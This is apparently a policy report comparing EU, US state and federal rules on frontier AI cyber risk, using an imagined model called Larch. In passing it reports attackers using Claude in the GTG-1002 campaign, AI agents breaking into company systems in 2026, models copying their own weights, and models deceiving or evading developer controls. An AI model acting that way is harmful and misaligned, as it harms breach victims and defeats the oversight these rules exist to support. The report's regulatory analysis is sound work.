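The company must then evaluate Larch itself, using methods that are at least "state of the art" and trying to draw out everything the model can do. It must match the resources of the attackers in its scenarios, including any supporting software they could use. If gangs run models inside a framework such as Cairn, testing Larch only in a chat window would not be enough. This requirement partly addresses Riegler and colleagues' objection that hacking ability depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

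The testers need enough time and computing power, and access to the version of Larch with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. The testers must also check how well the safeguards withstand jailbreaks. Qualified outside evaluators must run tests too, unless the company can't find any despite an early search, or Larch is no riskier than a model that has already been through the process.

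The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. For cyber offence, it must define tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do. The tiers have to be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. METR offers a template with sample wording for an unacceptable tier, based on a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks autonomously, but the Code does not prescribe this wording. The company might use these tiers for Larch:

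- Tier 1: the model helps a user exploit known vulnerabilities.
- Tier 2: the model takes over a small, weakly defended network without human help.
- Tier 3: the model takes over a well-secured network while a security team tries to stop it.

Suppose Larch, without safeguards, solves a range like The Last Ones in four of ten attempts but fails on harder ranges. It has reached Tier 2. With the safeguards on, testers need six hours to find a jailbreak. The company must leave a safety margin in its decision for anything the tests may have missed, such as a better scaffold next month or safeguards that fail.

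The company concludes that the risk of selling Larch to everyone is not acceptable. Under the Code, it has to hold back or restrict the release, add protections and repeat the assessment. It decides to sell Larch only to customers whose identity it has checked, and to monitor their requests for signs of an attack split across requests, like GTG-1002. The Code lists monitoring and staged access for vetted users as examples of suitable measures but does not require them, so another company could choose different measures if they reduced the risk enough.

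By the time it releases the model, the company must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report contains the company's reasons for the release, the test results and how the testers obtained them, and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If the company acts in good faith and sends an interim report, it may get up to 15 more business days to send the full version. These details would help officials notice if, for example, the company had tested Larch with too few tokens to reveal its full ability.

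The duty continues after release. If the company improves Larch in a way that materially changes its capabilities, it must complete a new assessment before offering the improved version. It must also update the report at least every six months while Larch is among its most capable models, unless the model has not changed or another exception applies. These rules would cover a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which improved between AISI's two rounds of tests.

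The main weakness of this process is that the company defines the tiers and decides for itself whether Larch is safe enough. The AI Office receives the report, but the company doesn't need its approval to release the model. A company under commercial pressure could set Tier 3 so high that no model would reach it for years. Officials would have to examine the justification closely to notice, and by then customers might already be using the model.

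### Protecting the imagined model from theft

Some of the company's staff assess what Larch can do, and others have to keep it from being stolen. Under the Code, the company sets a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its protections should withstand, given the model's current and expected capabilities. The goal must cover at least insiders and non-state outside attackers.

The glossary describes the outside attackers as comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. RAND's SL3 is designed to stop roughly this kind of opponent.

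This minimum does not include the intelligence services of powerful states. The company must also consider "other expected threat actors", and a state might well want Larch, but the Code leaves that judgement to the company. RAND's doubts that any developer could yet stop the strongest states make this easier to defend. Still, a company could meet the explicit minimum with protections that would not stop the most likely thieves of a valuable hacking model.

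The glossary defines insiders more broadly than usual, including AI models as well as employees and industrial spies, because a model might copy its own weights out of the company. The company therefore has to check the backgrounds of staff and contractors and run models in sandboxes, which are isolated environments that restrict what the models can reach.

To protect the weights, the company keeps a register of every copy, encrypts the files, limits who can access them and restricts how fast data can leave through certain connections. It also has staff watching for intrusions and hires people to try to break in. It can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify this in the Model Report. The report must also describe how far the company's protections follow relevant guidance, such as RAND's study, which the Code gives as an example.

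Commitment 6 of the Code, on security, covers "unauthorised access" as well as theft. It could therefore apply even when nobody steals the weights, as when outsiders used Mythos in April 2026.

The two parts of the company's work depend on each other. It found Larch acceptable to release partly because it checks customers and monitors their requests. A stolen copy would have neither protection, so the company's justification for releasing Larch no longer holds if it can't keep the weights secure.

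### When the security commitment ends

Commitment 6 exempts a model if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose weights are publicly available. If an open-weight model overtakes Larch eight months after Larch's release, a thief would gain little by stealing Larch, and the company could drop these protections without breaking the Code. On a literal reading, a model exactly as capable as the best open model is not exempt.

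The text does not specify which capabilities count. An open model could be better than Larch at languages and mathematics but much worse at writing exploits. Even within hacking, Kimi K3 lagged further behind the best closed models at writing finished exploits than on The Last Ones. If the company compared only general abilities, it might stop protecting a model that was still unusually useful to attackers. Comparing the models separately for each risk would be safer and fit the purpose of the exemption.

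The exemption also appears only in the Code. Article 55(1)(d) has no equivalent, so the law still requires providers to give models that carry systemic risk "adequate" protection, though an outdated model may need little.

The company could also end the security commitment by publishing Larch's weights. However, the Code requires it to consider how it releases a model when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Customer checks and request monitoring do not work on a downloaded copy, so Larch could pass the assessment as a hosted service and fail it as an open model, though the result again depends on the company's own judgement.

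### Reporting serious incidents

Article 55 requires providers to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". For signatories, the Code sets specific deadlines, which start when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must report even if it only has good reason to suspect that the model caused the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
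|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the removal of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm, which model was involved and how the company is responding. The company adds information at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. It then has 60 days to submit a final report that analyzes the root cause.

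The same rule covers both dangers. The company would have five days to report that criminals had used Larch to break into a bank or had stolen Larch's weights. The Code also counts indirect involvement, so the company can't ignore an attack merely because the criminals used Larch through another firm's product.

The two-day deadline applies only if the disruption is both serious and irreversible. Suppose the criminals shut down a water company's pumps and engineers restart them the next morning. The company that developed Larch might conclude that the five-day deadline applies instead. The extra three days could matter if the attackers were planning to hit other water companies the same week.

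These deadlines are much shorter than the about two months Anthropic took to disclose GTG-1002 voluntarily. If the intrusions counted as a serious breach, a first report to the AI Office would probably have been due while the investigation was still under way. The report would have gone only to authorities, so other possible victims would still have depended on Anthropic or the authorities to warn them.

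The deadlines also work only if the provider finds out about the incident. Under the Code, signatories are to look for incidents in media and police reports and give outsiders a way to report them. The Code also specifies that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to delay. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic informed the Commission of break-ins by their own agents before the public knew, according to the Indian Express article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

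### The delay for high-risk systems

The duties for high-risk systems, including Article 15, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for those covered by existing product rules. The delay did not cover the duties for general-purpose models.

Legislators said that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. Without standards, a provider would know it had to guard against data poisoning but might not know which tests would satisfy an inspector. Legislators concluded that keeping the original date could raise costs significantly without justification.

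Suppose a software firm builds a recruitment tool on Larch and sells the tool to employers in 2026. Larch's developer already has to protect the model from theft, but Article 15 does not yet require the software firm to protect the tool from manipulated CVs. If the firm puts the tool on the market before the new date and doesn't significantly change its design, it can keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements.

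### The overlap with the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law from 2024, sets security requirements for products with digital elements, from software to connected household appliances. Some of these products contain high-risk AI, so their makers could have faced two sets of cybersecurity rules.

To avoid this, a high-risk system that fulfils the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The maker must show this in the product's EU declaration of conformity, where it takes responsibility for meeting EU rules. The rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, and legislators repeated it in the AI Act through the Omnibus so that companies would notice it. The rule covers only cybersecurity, so the maker must still meet Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness.

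The shortcut also does not extend to Article 55. If Larch's developer sold an app that complied with the Cyber Resilience Act, this would not prove that the developer had protected Larch's weights adequately, or establish whether Larch could help someone attack another company's app. The overlap therefore saves much more work for companies that build AI into products than for frontier developers.

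### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers of models with systemic risk have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them or impose fines until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

The Commission can now fine a model provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 7 percent limit mentioned in some news reports applies to prohibited uses of AI, not to breaches of Article 55. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk, and in extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

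The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that this was the first use of the new powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and describes two groups. One concerned security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data.

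A provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. If its answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Without such evaluations, most of what the Office knows about a model comes from the developer. The Commission is building its own secure test environments for them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Unlike AISI, the AI Office has the legal power to test models but is still building the facilities.

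The AI Office sent security requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding that the documents the companies had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. A Commission spokesman explained the purpose of the requests in September, saying it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, etailment reports. Virkkunen later said that the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

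Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents of this kind, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. One difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market (Springlex, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). A developer could therefore argue that the law does not cover a model still in internal testing.

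On the other hand, Article 55 refers to risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use, and recital 115 calls for protection throughout the model's life. The exclusion would also not help a developer whose agent ran on a model already on sale. But if the exclusion does cover unreleased models, the Commission's power over a new model would be weakest before release, when its developer knows least about what it can do.

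### Criticism of the rules as vague and burdensome

The text supports the objection about vagueness. Providers must have "adequate" security and "appropriate" mitigations, run "state-of-the-art" evaluations and keep risks "acceptable". The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose, which gives a security manager little guidance. When Meta refused to sign in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained that the Code created legal uncertainties and went beyond the Act.

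The drafters deliberately chose flexible wording. They wrote in the Code's recitals that, because AI develops so quickly, providers should interpret the commitments in light of their purpose. A fixed list of hacking tests from July 2025 would have been nearly useless a year later, when models were solving cyber ranges that no model had solved before. The argument for flexibility is stronger for evaluations than for security, because encryption, access controls and staff vetting change slowly, and the Code is much more specific about them.

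The Code also places a burden on developers. According to CSET, its standard for risk management goes "far beyond current industry practices". A large developer can hire outside evaluators and spend a month on testing more easily than a new competitor can. The Code allows smaller companies to submit less detailed reports and offers them help from the AI Office, but they still have to assess the same four risks.

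In July 2025 the Commission rejected calls from European companies to pause the Act, but in November it responded to complaints about the Act's burden by proposing the changes that became the Omnibus. In the final text, legislators accepted that late standards and missing authorities had made the burden "heavier than expected". They gave providers of high-risk systems more time but left the duties for the most capable models in place.

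In a 2025 press release quoted by ASIS International, the Commission explained the duties for those models by citing risks such as chemical and biological weapons and loss of control. After the agents' break-ins in 2026, a Commission official said the incidents showed the importance of monitoring by developers, The Indian Express reported. That is a good reason to require monitoring, but it does not establish how much monitoring by a company would be enough.

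More guidance from the AI Office could help with that, but the office needs staff to write it. In 2025 the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code called for 100 staff in the office's AI safety unit, 200 for the Act as a whole, and regular reviews of the Code, for example every two years. The Omnibus entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources" without giving a number. Officials will also have to work out what the vague terms mean before they can fine a company for inadequate security, because they must be able to explain in court what adequate security would have been.

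## California, New York and Illinois: catastrophic risk as the ground for duties

The United States has no federal law like the EU AI Act, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers. Legislators in all three states justify the duties in these laws by the danger of a catastrophe. Their definitions of catastrophe are almost identical and include some cyberattacks. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents. They do not have to meet a set security standard or get approval before releasing a model.

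This approach began with SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He then convened a group of experts. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and legislators wrote SB 53 to enact those recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

### Which developers the laws cover

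The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. This threshold is ten times the EU's. Larch, the imagined model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, would exceed the EU's threshold but not California's.

Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most duties apply only to large developers. Smaller ones must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law's penalty clause mentions only large developers.

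Legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, though they acknowledged that these companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. However, revenue is a poor measure of how close a company is to the frontier, since a start-up with rich investors and few customers could train one of the most capable models in the world.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only build products on someone else's model have no duties as frontier developers under New York's version of the law. The law would therefore not cover a firm that turned a hosted model into a much better hacking agent, but Riegler and colleagues would place a duty to assess on such a firm.

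### The definition of catastrophic risk

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

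- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", or does something else without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The risk can come from how a developer stores a model or from how anyone uses it. If thieves copied a model from a badly protected server and set it to attack a power grid unsupervised, the definition could cover the result. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information available elsewhere in much the same form.

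Under the definition, a model only has to help a person with a weapon, but it has to carry out a cyberattack largely by itself. If terrorists made a nerve agent with a model's expert help and killed 60 people, the definition would cover it. If a gang used the same model to shut down a hospital's computers and 60 patients died, the definition would not cover it as long as the gang directed the attack. Legislators gave no reason for the difference. The findings at the start of the law list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers without limiting it to attacks that a model carries out alone.

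### GTG-1002 and the definition

The GTG-1002 campaign probably falls outside the definition, because people chose the targets and approved the main steps. A lawyer for the state could reply that Claude did most of the tactical work, and that an operator who spent a few minutes on the results of several hours' work was not exercising "meaningful" oversight. SB 53 does not define "meaningful". But the definition also requires that there be no meaningful intervention, and a person who decides whether an attack goes ahead has surely intervened.

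The campaign does not fit the third category either. Claude was doing what its users wanted, so it did not evade their control. The users, not the model, got around Anthropic's safeguards.

The harm was also too small, as far as anyone knows. Anthropic confirmed a handful of intrusions and reported no deaths. Espionage is particularly hard to count under this definition, because the victim still has the files that the spy copied. SB 53 covers intangible property, so a stolen trade secret might count as a loss, but a fall in the victim's share price does not.

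Newsom signed SB 53 about two weeks after Anthropic noticed the campaign and more than six weeks before the company published its findings, so California's legislators could not have taken the campaign into account. Legislators in New York and Illinois could have done so in 2026, but they kept the same wording.

Attacks since then have come closer to meeting the oversight requirement. In the autumn of 2026, a hacker's agents broke into the websites of more than 100 companies, apparently without anyone supervising the individual intrusions. The attack would have passed the property threshold only if a hundred victims had lost about $10 million each and a court had treated all the break-ins as a single incident. The theft of at least 600,000 credit card records would have needed to cause losses of nearly $1,700 per card. The threshold is better suited to an attack that disables a city's hospitals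 or a national payment system than to crimes like these, which do moderate harm to many victims.

There is a good argument for a high reporting threshold. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious hacking in one year, and a duty to report every such case could overwhelm a state office. But legislators could have chosen an intermediate threshold, such as the "serious cybersecurity breach" in the EU's Code of Practice.

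The narrow definition matters less for planning, because a developer has to consider what could foreseeably happen. GTG-1002 is evidence of what a more capable model might do, and AISI's cyber ranges are even more relevant because the agents there work without human help. A company whose model solved Zero Energy would struggle to argue that an unsupervised attack was unforeseeable, though it could still dispute whether the damage would reach $1 billion. The definition is most restrictive for incident reporting, where the harm must already have occurred.

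### Plans and the security of weights

A large developer's plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework, must cover ten subjects. They include how the company decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages the dangers of using a model internally.

One of the ten addresses AI as a target, requiring the company to describe its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. There is no minimum level of protection, so a company with RAND's SL2 protections and one with SL4 protections could both comply if each described its practices and followed them. The EU's Code, by contrast, sets a minimum for its signatories.

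The word "unreleased" is also unclear, and no definition in SB 53 settles its meaning. It could cover all weights that the developer has not published, including those of a hosted model already on sale, or only the weights of models that have not been launched. The first reading makes more sense, because a theft is no less dangerous once customers can pay to use the model.

A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a model, summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks and the involvement of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, by default every three months. The developer may remove details from published documents to protect trade secrets or its own security, but must explain the type of removal and keep the full version for five years. Allowing removals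 is sensible because a complete account of a company's defences would help a thief, but the public may therefore learn least about the part of the plan that concerns theft.

### Incidents that developers must report

A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of incident count:

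- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

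The first item leaves a gap. Suppose Larch were large enough for SB 53 to apply, and criminals copied its weights. The EU's Code would require its developer to report the theft within five days, but California would not require a report unless someone was hurt. If the criminals later used their copy to attack a hospital and a patient died, the developer would have 15 days to report the incident after discovering it. But the developer might never learn that its model was involved. A report soon after the theft would give the authorities time to warn likely victims.

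The whistleblower provisions of SB 53 use a broader definition, under which a theft of weights also counts if it leads to property damage. However, that definition only helps determine which employees are protected and does not extend the company's duty to report.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act differed more from California's law before the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* amended it. The amendment copies California's definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident. It also delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

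The plans New York requires must describe "in detail" how the company handles the same ten subjects, which may give officials grounds to reject a vague plan. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, will receive the reports. No large developer may develop or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement only identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and contains no evidence that the model is safe.

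Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as going a significant step further than the other two laws because it requires an annual audit by an independent third party. The details in the table come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

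| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of main duties | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in 2027, plans and audits in 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that it happened | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that it happened |
| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
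| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The Illinois auditor must have experience with experts in the safety of frontier models, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer cannot make payment depend on the audit's result. It must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

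Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from transparency to independent verification. The auditor mainly checks whether the company follows its own plan and the law's transparency rules. If a company promises to log every copy of its weights, the auditor can compare the log with the servers, but a promise of "appropriate" controls leaves much less to check. The audit does not test whether the model can hack or whether spies could steal it. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, which gives an auditor who hopes to be rehired some reason to be lenient.

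### The case for disclosure

California's legislators observed that the major developers already published safety plans voluntarily, but not all of them provided consistent and sufficient information. SB 53 makes these voluntary plans binding. The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer that breaks its published plan or makes a materially false statement about following it. Rivals, researchers and customers can compare plans, and employees who manage catastrophic risks are legally protected from retaliation if they report a breach.

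This approach also means legislators don't have to decide which security measures work, which RAND's experts disagreed about at the top two levels. A company can change its plan when it learns something new, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

That freedom also draws the main objection, because the company writes the standard that the state enforces. A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, so a cautious lawyer may advise the company to promise as little as possible. Stelling and colleagues gave such plans low scores in 2025, which suggests there was already plenty of room for vagueness. A company can also weaken its plan after a rival does so, if it publicly justifies the change.

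California also has limited means of enforcement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million and a much smaller share for the biggest developers. The EU's maximum is at least 3 percent of revenue.

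Disclosure probably works better against misuse than against theft. When a company claims that its hosted model refuses to help with attacks, outside researchers can test the model and publish what they find. But they cannot lawfully break into the company's servers to check whether the weights are secure, and the relevant pages of the plan may be redacted. Illinois's auditors could contribute most on theft, since they can read the unredacted plan and ask to see the controls.

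### Attempts to replace the state laws

Newsom presented SB 53 as a model for other states "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Others wanted federal pre-emption, where federal law displaces state law on the same subject, to stop states from writing such laws.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill much like California's, and the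 bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have imposed federal duties on frontier developers and, in exchange, blocked state laws on AI development for three years. States would largely have kept their authority over how people use AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

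Cybersecurity was one of the draft's four main themes, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). DLA Piper notes that the draft drew on existing cybersecurity bills and would have given CAISI, the federal testing centre that helped assess Kimi K3, a permanent legal basis. CAISI's director would have overseen evaluations of American and competing foreign AI systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, developers would have had to report critical safety incidents and deal with independent verification organisations.

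Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal proposal on frontier safety so far but thinks that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it would override so much state law. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze. One of them, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). AISI's tests support his point, since they show how far models' hacking ability advanced in less than two years.

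Supporters of pre-emption mainly worry about conflicting rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, told the same panel that different state requirements are especially costly for small businesses. His examples included online safety laws that require age checks while restricting the data needed for them. That problem is real but has little to do with frontier models, since the three frontier laws share their core definitions and apply their heaviest duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as an emerging common model. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours and undergoes an audit would meet most of the requirements in all three states.

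### The FRONTIER Act and the position in December 2026

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The three state laws mainly cover these subjects, although the word "new" leaves room for dispute about whether the bill would affect existing duties.

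The bill goes beyond disclosure. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the federal government could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The developer could demand a rapid hearing, where the government would have to justify its order. None of the three state laws contains such an emergency power.

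Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would expand incident reporting and adopt "floor preemption", which would leave in place state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes.

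Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026, so the state laws stood. Sponsors will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act in January because bills lapse when a Congress ends. Trump could veto a version he disliked, and the Democrats' majorities are too small to override him without Republican votes.

A federal floor would also require someone to decide which law is more protective, a question raised in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Suppose Congress required developers to report every theft of weights within five days. California's rule would clearly be weaker, because it allows 15 days and covers only thefts that lead to death or injury. New York's rule has the same limit on coverage but a stricter deadline of 72 hours, so a court would have to decide whether to compare it with the federal law as a whole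 or clause by clause.

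## Executive Order 14409: voluntary review of models that can hack

Without a federal law on frontier models, federal policy has come mainly from executive orders. These orders direct federal agencies, but they can impose duties on companies only where an existing law gives the president that power. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asks developers to let the government examine models with strong hacking abilities before other outside organisations get them.

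### The 2023 order and voluntary testing

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, was partly compulsory. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president power over industry for national defence, to require developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report to the government. These were large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in many targets. As an interim test, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold California later adopted.

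Developers had to report their training plans, the measures that protected their model weights, and the results of their safety tests. The order therefore covered AI as both a target and a tool. It did not require developers to wait for approval before releasing a model.

The government also tested models by agreement. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) recounts that Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. But voluntary testing continued, and the administration kept the institute, renaming it CAISI. For more than a year, the federal government required no reports from developers and had no formal plan for a model with exceptional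 hacking ability.

### How Mythos Preview changed the administration's position

Anthropic announced such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. It had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their defences before the model became more widely available.

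This left a private company to decide who would learn first about flaws in software that almost everyone uses, including the government. The Pentagon was in an awkward position because it had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk shortly before the announcement. The label barred defence contractors from using the company's technology, and Anthropic sued to overturn it.

*OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (Gold, 2026) reported that in late April the White House national cyber director discussed AI and cybersecurity with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and major banks. Mondaq also names OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as a reason the administration changed its mind.

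Officials first drafted a stricter order. According to Tom's Hardware, an early draft would have made vetting compulsory, and the draft that Trump abandoned in May would have given the government 90 days of access. Trump called off a signing ceremony planned for 21 May, saying the stricter version could have hurt American competitiveness. Some websites wrongly give 21 May as the date of the order.

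Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* describes the bargaining, citing an unnamed source. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and his former AI czar, secured the shorter period and kept the arrangement voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, also pressed for a clause against compulsory licensing.

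| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations, as an interim test | Models that the NSA director designates for their cyber abilities |
| What developers provide | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model |
| Legal force | Compulsory | Voluntary |

Officials can learn more from access to a model than from a report about it, because they can run their own tests. But the 2026 order does not require developers to give them access.

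### What the order tells agencies to do

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins with the government's own computers. Within 30 days, officials had to prioritise defending national security systems, Pentagon networks and civilian agencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, had to issue directives and guidance. It also had to help states, local authorities and critical infrastructure operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

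The Treasury had to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The NSA is the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for vulnerabilities, checks reported flaws, and decides which need patches first.

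Suppose three companies use AI to examine the same banking software. Without coordination, its maintainers might receive three reports of a minor flaw and overlook a fourth that describes a way into customers' accounts. The clearinghouse could combine the duplicates, confirm the serious flaw and help get a patch to every affected bank. The banks would benefit even without access to the model that found the flaw.

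The order also gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or to commit further crimes during a break-in. It names existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud but creates no new offence. This puts responsibility on the attacker, which is fair, but prosecutors can rarely reach hackers who work for a foreign state, such as those Anthropic blamed for GTG-1002.

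### Covered models and trusted partners

Section 3, which contains the request to developers, gave officials 60 days to build a classified process for measuring a model's cyber abilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models meet that threshold after consulting other officials.

Suppose the developer of Larch, the imagined model that was unusually good at programming, takes part. The developer can ask the government during development whether Larch qualifies. If the NSA director designates Larch, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. The stated aim is to promote secure innovation and strengthen critical infrastructure, but the order has no criteria for choosing the partners.

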